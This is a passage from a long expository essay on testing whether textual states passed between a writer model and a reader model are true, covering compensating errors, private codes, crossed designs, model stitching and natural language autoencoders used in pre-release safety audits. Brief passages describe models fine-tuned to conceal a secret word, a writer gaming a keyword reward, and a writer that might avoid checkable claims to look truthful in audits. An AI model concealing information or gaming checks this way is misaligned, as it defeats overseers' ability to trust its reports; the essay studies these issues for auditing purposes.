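In two of the four rows, there were no errors to compensate for in winter, so the failure shows only that the pair's accuracy depended on something about winter, not that its errors had been cancelling. Assuming that the reader always subtracts the same amount rules out the last two rows, but the failure could still be due to either compensating errors or a writer that went wrong.

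A reader can also take a state literally and still predict badly in a new setting. For example, a reader trained only on winter days may get a summer afternoon's temperature wrong when given a true statement about the morning, because it has not learned how quickly summer days warm up.

Dingeto traced a failure like this to the reader, which in this case was a probe, a simple program that extracts a fact directly from a model's activations rather than from text. After the model had trained for another 1,500 steps, probes fitted to its earlier activations did little better than chance. The facts were still in the activations, because Dingeto restored the probes' performance in all nine cases by comparing old and new activations and working out a simple mathematical transformation between them. The probes' low scores alone would have been equally consistent with the model having lost the facts.

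Success at a whole task is even harder to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that act in simple grid worlds described in text. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. The researchers measured whether a model had the information separately from whether it acted on it, but they acknowledge that these measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

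Correcting the writer would also introduce an error, because the reader's predictions from a true winter state would be 5 degrees too low. This looks like clear evidence of compensation only if the reader stays fixed. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes cases in which improving one model makes the next model in the chain worse even after retraining, for example because the improved output calls for a more complex rule than the next model can learn. This can happen even if no errors cancelled beforehand.

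The opposite problem occurs when the reader adapts so quickly that nobody notices the break. Suppose that each evening the reader corrects the amount it subtracts by half of that day's error. Its summer predictions are 3 degrees too low on the first day, 1.5 on the second, and less than 0.05 by the seventh. Over a 90-day summer the average error is under 0.1 degrees, although the state overstates the temperature by 2 degrees throughout. To see the failure, an experimenter has to stop the reader from learning during the test, or at least look at the first few predictions separately.

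### Good directions from an impossible map

A change that seems small to a person can break a model whose ordinary predictions are almost perfect. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained language models on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training example contained a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, and the model learned to predict the next direction. One model trained on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the shortest-route model's routes were the shortest possible, even for trips absent from the training data.

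The researchers then introduced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model still produced a valid route to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each step | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
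| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

In the shortest-route data, the taxi always follows a shortest route. A model can use this regularity to predict turns well without learning which turns to make elsewhere. Random walks have no such regularity, which probably explains why the model trained on them handled the shift much better.

Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a street map from the routes that the random-walk model produced. The result included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so a few slips alone do not explain the result. The random-walk model therefore handled detours at half of its steps without having a coherent map. Passing one shift test is evidence about how a model handles that shift, but much weaker evidence about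 the rest of what it has learned.

They also propose a more direct test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination ahead. The shortest-route model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. The researchers use a version of Connect Four, in which players fill a grid of seven columns, to explain why ordinary accuracy misses the problem. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full.

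Language models solving puzzles in ordinary English had the same weakness. GPT-4, now an old model, solved every seating puzzle when the clues were complete. But it scored 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different clues alike when they left the same seating plans possible. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends this work with adversarial sequences, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. These are very different from the inputs a natural shift would produce.

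The only state in these experiments is internal, so there is no text to misread. A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), comes closer to a written state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it further to output the whole board. The boards it produced were often wrong, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the real one.

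No reader, including the model, has to compensate for such an error. A literal reader that applied the rules of Othello to the wrong board would still find the right set of moves. The error would matter if the question were which player has more pieces. A change in the task would therefore expose the false state, though a change in the mix of games might not.

The study's main example also changes the task. The researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. When the researchers gave a comparison model the planets' true masses, velocities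 and positions, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

This shows that a model can forecast orbits very accurately without usable knowledge of gravity. It is weaker evidence about what the original model contained, because further training changes the model and requires a new kind of output. The temperature example is ambiguous in the same way, since poor answers could come from missing knowledge or from a failure to use it.

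A related test in the study also cannot detect a private code. It checks whether a model treats two situations alike exactly when their true states are the same. Vafa and colleagues note that the result therefore doesn't depend on how the model represents the state, which they consider an advantage. But with a textual state, a pair that had swapped "locked" and "unlocked" could pass.

### What surviving every shift would prove

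Success under every possible change may prove more than success under one kind of detour. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, formalize this idea as a theorem. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. The environment is a network of variables in which some cause others. A causal model of the environment consists of a graph of these causes and the probabilities that go with them.

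The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change one variable in a way that depends only on that variable's own value. For example, an intervention might fix the variable, add a constant to it or reverse a yes-or-no value. The experimenter may also mix interventions, so that each happens with some probability. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes the best decision under every such mixture, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects the payoff.

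An invented example with a single variable shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether a door is locked and wins one point if it is right. The door is normally locked with a probability *p* that we do not know. We tell the agent that, with probability *q*, somebody has forced the lock open. The probability that the door is locked is now *p*(1 − *q*), and the best bet changes from "locked" to "unlocked" when this falls below 0.5. If the agent changes its bet at *q* = 0.375, then

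*p* = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

We can work out the probability from the point at which the agent's decision changes, even though the agent never states it. The full proof does this for a whole network of variables.

Real agents are not perfect, so a second theorem allows for regret, the average payoff an agent loses compared with the best decision. If the betting agent's regret can be as high as 0.1 points, it could change its bet anywhere between *q* = 0.31 and *q* = 0.44, and our estimate of *p* could be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. In general, when the regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be missing from the model.

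Richens and Everitt need several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that some shifts would change it.
- The agent knows which shift has happened.
- The agent does well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe.

Their result holds for "almost all" environments, since in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

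The theorem is stronger because it assumes the agent knows about the shift. An agent that can cope with a shift without being told about it could also cope if told, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. The condition about all relevant variables is far more restrictive. No experiment in this area comes close to testing every intervention, and Richens and Everitt expect only partial causal knowledge from an agent that copes with fewer.

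Predictions satisfy the condition about decisions, because forecasting whether a door will open does not affect whether it opens. An agent that uses its textual state to choose moves in a game does not satisfy it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents that act on their environment and can pursue many different goals, but assumes that the agent sees the whole environment. Agents that care only about the immediate result are an exception, because they can behave optimally without knowing how their actions change the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment, as agents with a textual state usually do.

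These theorems apply to the writer and reader as a pair. If the pair predicted well under every intervention, someone with access to its predictions could reconstruct the causes at work, even if the state didn't describe them. The reinterpreting pair predicts as well as the literal pair whatever anyone does to the locks, so it satisfies the same conditions. The reconstruction would therefore give the correct probability that a door is locked, even though every headline would be false. Robustness can thus be strong evidence that the pair has knowledge without being evidence that the text expresses it.

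### Textual descriptions outside their training data

Gao and colleagues tested their text-game models on 439 records of play from TextWorld and 60 from ScienceWorld, all from games kept out of training. The training games came from the same two environments, so these records are a better test of whether the models had memorized particular games than of whether errors had been cancelling. The nine-step predictions introduce a different, mild shift because they are made from repeatedly updated states.

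They also write that strict mediation removes "the decoder's ability to compensate for encoder errors", where the decoder is the reader and the encoder is the writer. This is true when the writer leaves information out, because the reader cannot recover it. But a reader can still compensate when the state contains the information in a distorted form, as the repairing and reinterpreting readers do in the door example. If readers could not do this, a distribution shift would have little left to expose.

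The closest experiment on a jointly trained pair uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four models to modified versions of those models, without retraining the autoencoders. Most of the modified versions had been trained further to conceal a secret word. Reconstruction worsened noticeably only for the largest of the four models.

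This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse an NLA, but a pair with a stable code could also keep its score. The drop for the largest model does not show which half of the pair performed worse. A score can also hold up because the extra training hardly changed the activations, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured the size of that change. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the typical variation between neutral prompts.

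The researchers also tested the writer without the reader, using inputs quite unlike those in its training. In the classic example of such a test, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" should give something close to the numbers for "queen". The researchers built about 30,000 such combinations from activations and checked whether the writer's description contained the expected word. In the most favorable position, it did 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

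Descriptions that consistently used "market" to mean "forest" would have failed this test, because the researchers compared the descriptions with an ordinary English word they had chosen in advance. The same is true of another result. When they subtracted an original model's activation from that of the version with a secret, the writer's description of the difference included the secret word for most of the models. Both results concern single words, so the rest of a description could still contain many false details.

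No published experiment seems to have trained a writer and reader together on textual states, then changed one regularity at a time while checking whether the states were true. One may well exist, though, because the research is recent and scattered across several fields.

### An experiment that would test the pair

TextWorld would be a good place to run this test, because it generates as many games as needed and keeps a complete list of the true facts. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) already has a suitable system for this environment, in which one model writes a description of the current situation and another uses it to choose actions. The description covers the player's location, the connections between rooms, the objects, the inventory and progress toward the goal, but is not allowed to include plans. An experimenter could add a third model that reads the description and predicts the game's next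 reply.

The training games would contain regularities that a reader could exploit. For example, 80% of containers might be closed, and each container might carry a usually accurate note about whether it is closed. The experimenter would train perhaps ten writer-reader pairs from different random starting points, half jointly and half with a frozen reader, because a frozen reader cannot learn a code. Training would then stop. Separate sets of test games would change the share of closed containers, make the notes useless, or describe containers in unfamiliar words so that the writer makes new kinds of mistakes.

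Each set would need three measurements: the accuracy of the pair's predictions, the truth of the states, and the accuracy of a fixed program that takes the states literally and applies the rules of the game. The program's accuracy is what a competent literal reader would have reached from the same text. Each column of the table shows how a shift would affect one measurement.

| Explanation | Truth of the states | Literal program | Pair's predictions |
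|---|---|---|---|
| The writer fails and the reader is literal | Falls | Falls | Fall |
| The reader lacks competence | Stays high | Stays high | Fall |
| The reader had relied on the changed cue | Stays low | Stays low | Fall |
| The pair has a stable private code | Stays low | Stays low | Stay high |

The predictions get worse in three of the four cases, and only the other two measurements tell those three apart. The code shows up only as a large gap between the pair and the literal program, which is already present before any shift and doesn't change with it. A repairing reader also produces such a gap in the training games, so the shift is still useful for distinguishing a reader that depends on the notes from one that has learned a code.

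The test sets could be small. With 100 containers, chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 5 points and a score of 95% by about 2, so the two are easy to tell apart. Smaller effects would be harder to detect, and a real reader might rely on the notes for some containers and on a code for others. The literal program would also need the complete rules of the game, which are available in TextWorld but not for a paragraph about a student or a patient. In those settings, the experimenter would need to edit the text and observe how the reader's predictions change.

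## Changing the state and the reader separately, and checking the state directly

A distribution shift tests a writer and a reader together, so a pair with a complete private code can pass. An experimenter who has several pairs can instead give every reader the states from every writer and score all the combinations, which statisticians call a crossed design. Errors that cancel within a pair usually stop cancelling when either the writer or the reader is replaced with one from another pair.

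### Every state with every reader

In the door example, the experimenter needs two sets of states for the same 100 doors, one with true headlines and one with false. The log entries below the headlines are the same in both sets and correct in 95 cases. Each of the four readers then predicts from both sets.

| Headlines | Literal reader | Ignoring reader | Repairing reader | Reinterpreting reader |
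|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 100% | 80% | 95% | 0% |
| Always false | 0% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

The ignoring and repairing readers score the same with both sets because neither uses the headline.

The averages are uninformative for the literal and reinterpreting readers. True and false headlines both average 50% over these two readers, and each reader averages 50% over the two sets of headlines. The results depend entirely on which reader gets which headlines.

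A standard way to analyze such a table is to split each score into four parts:

score = *m* + *a*(state) + *b*(reader) + *c*(state, reader)

Here *m* is the average of all the scores. The main effects are *a*, which is how far the average for a set of states lies above or below *m*, and *b*, which is the same difference for a reader. The interaction, *c*, is the remainder, which depends on the combination of states and reader. For the literal and reinterpreting readers, *m* is 50, both main effects are zero, and the interaction is +50 for the original pairs and −50 for the swapped ones.

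Ordinary mistakes produce a different pattern. Suppose one writer is always right and another gets 20% of headlines wrong. One literal reader makes no mistakes, and another misreads 10% of headlines at random. With the better writer, the two readers score 100% and 90%. With the worse writer, they score 80% and 74%. The worse writer lowers the average by 18 points and the careless reader lowers it by 8, but the interaction is only 1 point. A state that scores badly with every reader is probably faulty itself, as is a reader that scores badly with every state.

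A large interaction can occur without a private code. Comparing the literal reader with the ignoring reader gives an interaction of 25 points simply because only the literal reader uses the headline. A private code is a more likely explanation when a state and a reader work well together but each works badly with other partners.

Even then, the experimenter cannot tell from the scores which pair uses the code. The literal pair also fails when it swaps partners with the reinterpreting pair, and the four scores would be the same if the labels "true" and "false" were exchanged along with "literal" and "reinterpreting". To tell the pairs apart, the experimenter needs either a set of states known to be true or a reader known to be literal. If somebody has tried the 100 handles, the true headlines are known, and the literal reader is the one that succeeds with them and fails with the false ones.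 The experimenter can then use that reader to grade other writers' states.

A majority vote is no substitute. With three reinterpreting readers and one literal reader, the false headlines average 75% and the true ones 25%.

### Two crossed experiments

Berthon and van der Schaar tried different combinations of writer and reader on simulated students. When GPT-4o filled both roles in this test, it predicted 80.9% of answers correctly. They then kept GPT-4o in one role and put a weaker model in the other. The last column comes from their separate tests of each weaker model in both roles.

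| Weaker model | GPT-4o writes, weaker model reads | Weaker model writes, GPT-4o reads | Weaker model does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 76.5% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.5% | 77.5% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5% | 66.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.5% | 64.9% | 61% |

Each row, together with the 80.9% for GPT-4o alone, makes a small crossed design. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the writer raises accuracy by 13 points, averaged over the two readers. Replacing it as the reader raises accuracy by only 3 points. Across the four designs, pairs in which one model does both jobs beat mixed pairs by 0 to 3 points, which could well be chance. Each model's summaries were about as useful to the other model as to itself, as expected for models that weren't trained together.

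The researchers also knew what each simulated student could do, so they could compare GPT-4o's summaries with correct descriptions. GPT-4o's predictions were 98% accurate with the correct descriptions, 17 points higher than with its own summaries. Most of the errors it made with its own summaries therefore came from the text. The correct descriptions were also complete, so the 17 points include the effect of missing facts as well as false ones.

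*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) uses a larger design. Five models wrote out their reasoning on 100 problems that require calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. Another model removed any explicit statement of the answer, and each of the five then answered the problems using each model's edited reasoning.

| Source of the reasoning | Nemotron 1.5B reads | OpenThinker 7B reads | GPT-OSS 20B reads | QwQ 32B reads | DAPO 32B reads |
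|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 45% | 36% | 38% |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14% | 15% | 24% | 30% | 34% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21% | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26% | 44% | 43% | 40% | 44% |
| QwQ 32B | 34% | 37% | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| DAPO 32B | 31% | 40% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

The models averaged 32.0% with their own reasoning and 32.6% with another model's. The comparison is fair because each writer and each reader appears once in the five original pairs and four times in the 20 mixed pairs, so a particularly good writer raises both averages. Which model wrote the reasoning mattered more than whether the reader had written it, with averages ranging from 23% for Nemotron's reasoning to 39% for GPT-OSS's.

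These readers could also see the problem, so they could bypass the text, but this did not always help. GPT-OSS scored 45% with no reasoning and only 24% with Nemotron's reasoning. It could have ignored or repaired the text, but apparently followed it to wrong answers. As in the student experiment, nobody had trained the models together, so the result does not show how a jointly trained pair would do.

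### Replacing the reader

An experimenter with only one writer-reader pair can still give the writer's states to a new reader that has never been paired with that writer. If the new reader does much worse, the original pair may have had a private code, but the new reader may also just be weak. Qwen2.5-3B predicted 71.5% of answers from the same GPT-4o summaries that let GPT-4o mini predict 82.1%, so anyone who had tried only the Qwen model would have underestimated the summaries. The experimenter should therefore first check that a new reader predicts well from states known to be true.

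Training the new reader makes it more competent, but it may also learn to compensate for errors in the state. Berthon and van der Schaar trained Gemma 3 12B to predict real students' answers from summaries written by GPT-5. On one set of Chinese school data in English translation, its predictions were 83% accurate, compared with 76% for GPT-5 reading its own summaries. The students had answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so a reader that always predicted "correct" would have scored higher than both. Some of the improvement may well come from learning that most answers are right, information an untrained reader lacked. GPT-5 wrote the summaries in both cases, so the higher score is not evidence of truer summaries.

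A new reader can also share the old one's faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

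Later results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

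Although these studies measured wrong answers to questions rather than misreadings of a state, their results still make it risky to treat three language models as independent readers, especially if one company made them all.

### People and models as readers

A person is less likely to share a language model's faults. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, an early method that compared people with language models, measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* for models that answer a question and write an explanation in words. A second model, the simulator, predicts the first model's answer from the question and the explanation.

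High accuracy alone would not show that the explanation was informative. The simulator might have guessed the answer from the question, or the explanation might simply state it. To deal with the first possibility, Hase and colleagues subtract the simulator's accuracy without the explanation, much as an experimenter might blank a textual state. To deal with the second, they check whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, they count the explanation as leaking. They calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

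LAS = ½ (gain when leaking + gain when not leaking)

In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer. They raise the simulator's accuracy from 85% to 95%, while the other 20 mislead it and lower its accuracy from 60% to 40%. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, which looks like a benefit. The adjusted score weights the two groups equally despite their different sizes, so it is ½ (10 − 20) = −5.

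The adjustment made a large difference on a set of commonsense questions. The simulator was 90.1% accurate with explanations written by people and 92.3% accurate with those from one type of model, but the adjusted scores were 14.7 and −1.3, respectively. A similar adjustment would be useful for a textual state that contains the forecast itself, since a reader can copy the forecast and ignore the rest.

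Three of the researchers also acted as simulators on 600 examples. People and models were each better at predicting answers from their own kind, by an average of 12.8 points. This is an interaction like the one in the door example, though much smaller. Models may write in a way that other models can use better, but the difference could also arise because the simulator had trained on the explanations and the researchers had not. The models in this experiment are now very old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones.

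### Translating between pairs

When a state fails with a new reader, an experimenter can try to translate it. In the door example, swapping "locked" and "unlocked" in the false headlines raises a literal reader's score from 0% to 100%. The same swap is applied to every headline, so it adds no information about any particular door, and the headlines must already have contained that information.

Researchers have used a similar method, called model stitching, to compare neural networks for image recognition. A neural network calculates in layers, and the early layers turn an image into lists of numbers that the later layers use to classify it. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, with a small trainable layer between them. They kept everything else frozen.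 Write *r* for the early part, *A* for the later part and *s* for the layer between them. The test looks for the *s* that gives the lowest error:

stitched error = min over *s* of error(*A* ∘ *s* ∘ *r*)

Here ∘ means that the output of the part on its right goes into the part on its left. The stitching penalty is this error minus the second network's original error. For networks that differed only in their random starting points, the error rose by at most 3 percentage points. Even networks trained by quite different methods could be stitched together with little increase in error.

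The layer joining the two networks has to be simple, because a powerful one could solve the task itself. Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one and found a high penalty, as expected. When they instead retrained all the later layers, the result could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one. Similarly, a translator free to rewrite the whole state about a door could learn to copy the log entry into the headline, and it would then score 95% however bad the original headline was.

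Later researchers found that even simple stitches can be misleading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy by joining layers from very different depths of two networks. They suspect that the stitch produced values that happened to work but differed from those the later layers normally receive. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that a stitch can succeed too easily if it only has to match the final outputs, and proposes also matching the later layers' internal activity.

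Stitching, like the definition for concept-based models, treats relabeling as harmless. But a textual state that works only after translation will mislead people who read it as ordinary English.

### Editing one fact

Changing a single fact in the state shows whether the reader uses that fact and in what sense. If the experimenter changes "The door is unlocked" to "The door is locked", the literal reader now predicts that the door will stay shut, while the reinterpreting reader now predicts that it will open. The ignoring and repairing readers do not change their forecasts.

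If editing a sentence changes the prediction as expected, that does not show that the original sentence was true. The literal reader's prediction changes in the same way whether the edit corrects a false headline or falsifies a true one. An unchanged prediction is also ambiguous, because other sentences may convey the same information, as in the descriptions whose themes remained after any one detail was removed.

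Berthon and van der Schaar removed every question about one operation, such as addition, from the record of a student's answers, so that the writer of the summary had no evidence about it. When they then added one correct sentence about the student's mastery of that operation to the summary, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.1%. If the test questions were evenly divided among the four operations and the sentence helped with only one, accuracy on that operation rose by about 17 points. GPT-4o was clearly using the sentence roughly as intended. Repeating the test with a false sentence would show whether it also follows such statements when they are wrong.

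Another experiment compared two ways of supplying a student's misconceptions during the writer's training. Giving them to the writer raised its later accuracy without that help from 80.2% to 84.0%. Adding them to the finished summary instead hardly changed accuracy, which went from 79.4% to 79.9%, probably because the reader already had the facts and the writer gained little by learning to find them. Correcting a state by hand can therefore improve the current prediction without improving the next state.

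### A frozen agent as the reader

In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a reader's outputs to compute a training reward for models that predict what a text environment will show next. The environment was either TextWorld or WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a particular product. The reader was a frozen language model, the reference agent. Huang and colleagues gave it both the predicted page and the real one, and compared how likely it was to take the action that a stronger agent had taken next. The usual method is to compare the wording of the two pages.

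Write ℓ for the average log-probability that the reference agent gives to each token of that action. The reward is

*R* = −|ℓ(predicted page) − ℓ(real page)|

The reward is highest, at zero, when the action is equally likely after both pages. It falls if a page hides the right action or makes it too easy to find. Because the agent is frozen, it cannot learn a private code from the model that writes the pages.

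To test this measure, the researchers edited 100 real observations and scored each edited version against the original, with 1 as the best score.

| Edit | Reference agent's score | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Irrelevant content added | 0.845 | 0.891 |
| Irrelevant content removed | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Order shuffled | 0.671 | 1.000 |
| Object needed for the next action removed | 0.100 | 0.961 |

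Word overlap penalized the loss of the crucial object less than the loss of irrelevant content, because the object takes up only a few words. GPT-4o made the same mistake, with scores of 0.824 and 0.466, when it compared the pages without knowing the next action.

The reference agent reveals what matters for one action but little about the rest of the state. In one TextWorld game, the model predicted that a refrigerator contained a bell pepper and a lettuce, but it actually contained half a bag of chips and a lettuce. The player only needed the lettuce, so the false pepper didn't affect its actions. The reward would also do little to discourage such a mistake, even though the mistake would mislead someone who wanted to know what was in the refrigerator.

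The results may also depend on the choice of reader. The agent Qwen3-8B completed 29 of 200 tasks in the real store. For these 29 tasks, the researchers also took the actions it had chosen in the simulated store and replayed them in the real one. Before training with the new reward, the replayed actions succeeded in 10 tasks. After training with Qwen3-8B itself as the reference agent, they succeeded in 14, compared with 10 and 11 when two other models were the reference. However, the larger Qwen3-32B did best with a reference agent from a different company, so models do not consistently benefit from a reader of their own kind. The differences are only a few tasks, and the researchers trained each version only once.

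Replaying actions in the real environment is a stronger test because it does not depend on the reference agent. In TextWorld, a very small agent solved none of the 200 games but appeared to solve 42.5% of them inside the original simulation. Training with the new reward reduced the apparent success rate to 9.5%.

### Checking the claims

The most direct way to test a textual state is to compare its claims with independent evidence. Glymour's bootstrapping does this, and so does the reward for names that appear in a source text.

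One of Berthon and van der Schaar's simulated students shows what the comparison can add. The student had mastered addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, made mistakes with negative numbers and with the number 6, and forgot to carry when adding. The trained writer correctly reported the strengths in addition and multiplication and the failure in division. It described subtraction as a weakness, "especially with negative results", and reported trouble multiplying by 6 or 7, but did not mention carrying.

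The claim about subtraction is wrong as a diagnosis but useful for prediction, because this student does get subtractions with negative results wrong. A reader that took the claim literally would predict many of those failures correctly without compensating for anything. A teacher who believed the summary might spend a week on subtraction when the problem was negative numbers. Comparing the claim with the list of the student's known skills reveals the error, but nobody has such a list for real students.

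Some errors are visible in the text alone. In a summary of a real student, GPT-4o wrote that the student excelled at rounding numbers greater than 1 to one significant figure, but later listed rounding to one significant figure among the student's difficulties. These claims can hardly both be true, yet the reader predicted all four test questions correctly.

Other claims can be tested with new observations. The same summary listed dividing whole numbers by decimals as a difficulty, which a teacher could check with five new questions. A shorter summary described the same student as having "a solid foundation in key areas", and it is hard to think of answers that would refute this. A writer that learns to avoid checkable claims could therefore look more truthful in an audit. Counting the uncheckable claims would at least reveal the tactic.

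A superficial check is easy to satisfy. Berthon and van der Schaar rewarded their writer for using the word "misconception", whether or not the misconceptions it described were real. The share of summaries containing the word rose from under 80% to over 95% within a few training steps.

Checking thousands of claims usually requires a language model as the judge, so the check again depends on a reader. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overestimates the accuracy of those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. This is less of a risk when the judge is given the correct facts, as GPT-5 was when it graded the summaries of simulated students.

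Even a perfect check of the state establishes only whether the text is true, and doesn't test the reader. A reader that repairs errors might override the log entry's mistakes while the headline is true, and nobody would know what it does with a false headline until one appeared. Editing the text helps establish how the reader uses it.

### Another reader, another assumption

Someone persuaded by Duhem could object that none of this solves the original problem. Testing a state with a new reader assumes that reader is literal and competent. Testing that assumption requires states known to be true, and somebody has to read those states too. Every test adds an auxiliary assumption that needs its own test, so the process never ends.

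Every test relies on assumptions, as the objection says, but a set of tests can be much stronger than any one of them if their assumptions are unlikely to fail together. In the earlier Bayesian example, a reader predicted correctly with probability 0.93 from a true state and 0.42 from a false one, so one correct prediction raised the probability that the state was true from 0.5 to 0.69.

Suppose three readers each make one correct prediction from the same state. If their faults are independent, the probability becomes

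0.93³ / (0.93³ + 0.42³) = 0.92

If all three readers have the same faults and always succeed or fail together, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 0.69. If the readers are equally likely to be independent or to have the same faults, it is 0.78. With three independent readers making one prediction each, the probability exceeds 0.71, the most a single reader could reach when literal and compensating readers were equally accurate.

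Agreement among readers is evidence for the text only when their predictions are also correct, because readers that all follow a false text literally will agree with one another. Pal and colleagues found that giving models the same reasoning raised the rate at which they gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of those shared answers were wrong.

Independent readers are best at ruling out a private code. Three readers that have had no contact with the writer are unlikely to all interpret "locked" as unlocked by chance. They are less useful for ruling out repair, because all three can find the same clue in the text. If the log entry is usually right, any competent reader may use it to override the headline. The experimenter can remove the log entry and test all three again, or choose readers with different weaknesses, such as a person, a fixed program and a language model.

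## Evidence from safety audits, where the true state is unknown

All of these tests need some known truth, such as the results of trying 100 door handles or a list of a student's skills. Auditors examining an AI model before its release often lack this. They want to know what the model assumed or intended when it gave an answer, and the most readable evidence may be a description of its activations by a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

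Denamganaï separates claims about the text a model was reading, claims about what its activation contains, and claims about the whole process behind its answer, including plans and intentions. Anyone with the transcript can check a claim about the text. Auditors care mostly about plans and intentions, which usually can't be determined from the transcript. They can still work out what else should be true if a description is right, and look for it.

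### An English message and a Russian reply

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one example from Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's pre-release tests, the model replied in Russian to a desperate user who wrote in English at three in the morning, drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

The auditors read descriptions of the model's activation at each word. The description at "next", before any mention of vodka, included the words "the text opens with Russian". The one at "sitting" suggested broken English, probably translated from Russian. The system card calls the tool that produced these descriptions an activation oracle, and the later paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presents the case as an NLA finding.

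The first statement is literally false, because the message is in English. The auditors took it to mean that the model had assumed the user was a native Russian speaker. They were reinterpreting the text, much as the reader in the door example inverts headlines, and they needed evidence that their interpretation was right.

Some of the evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that researchers can label. A feature for Russia also became active at "next". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so it was not relying on the word "vodka" alone. The researchers then searched for language names in the descriptions of five transcripts where the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions named the right language well before the model used it, and rarely named other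 foreign languages.

The assumption was persistent and often came before any plausible cue, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data. They thought somebody might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for signs of a foreign author in English text. They later found training data that matched this description.

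This finding supports their interpretation independently of the reconstruction score. The score depends on the NLA's writer and reader, which may share a private code, but neither could affect what was in the training data. The search could also have failed. Suppose, using invented figures, that auditors would find such data in half of the cases where a model had assumed a foreign user, and in 1 of 50 cases where it had not. If the odds were even beforehand, finding the data would raise them to 25 to 1.

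Finding the faulty training data supports only the descriptions' general claim that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, not their other details. An auditor might also have suspected the training data from the Russian replies alone, so the descriptions deserve only part of the credit for the finding. The faulty data clearly existed, but proving that it caused the Russian replies would require retraining the model without it.

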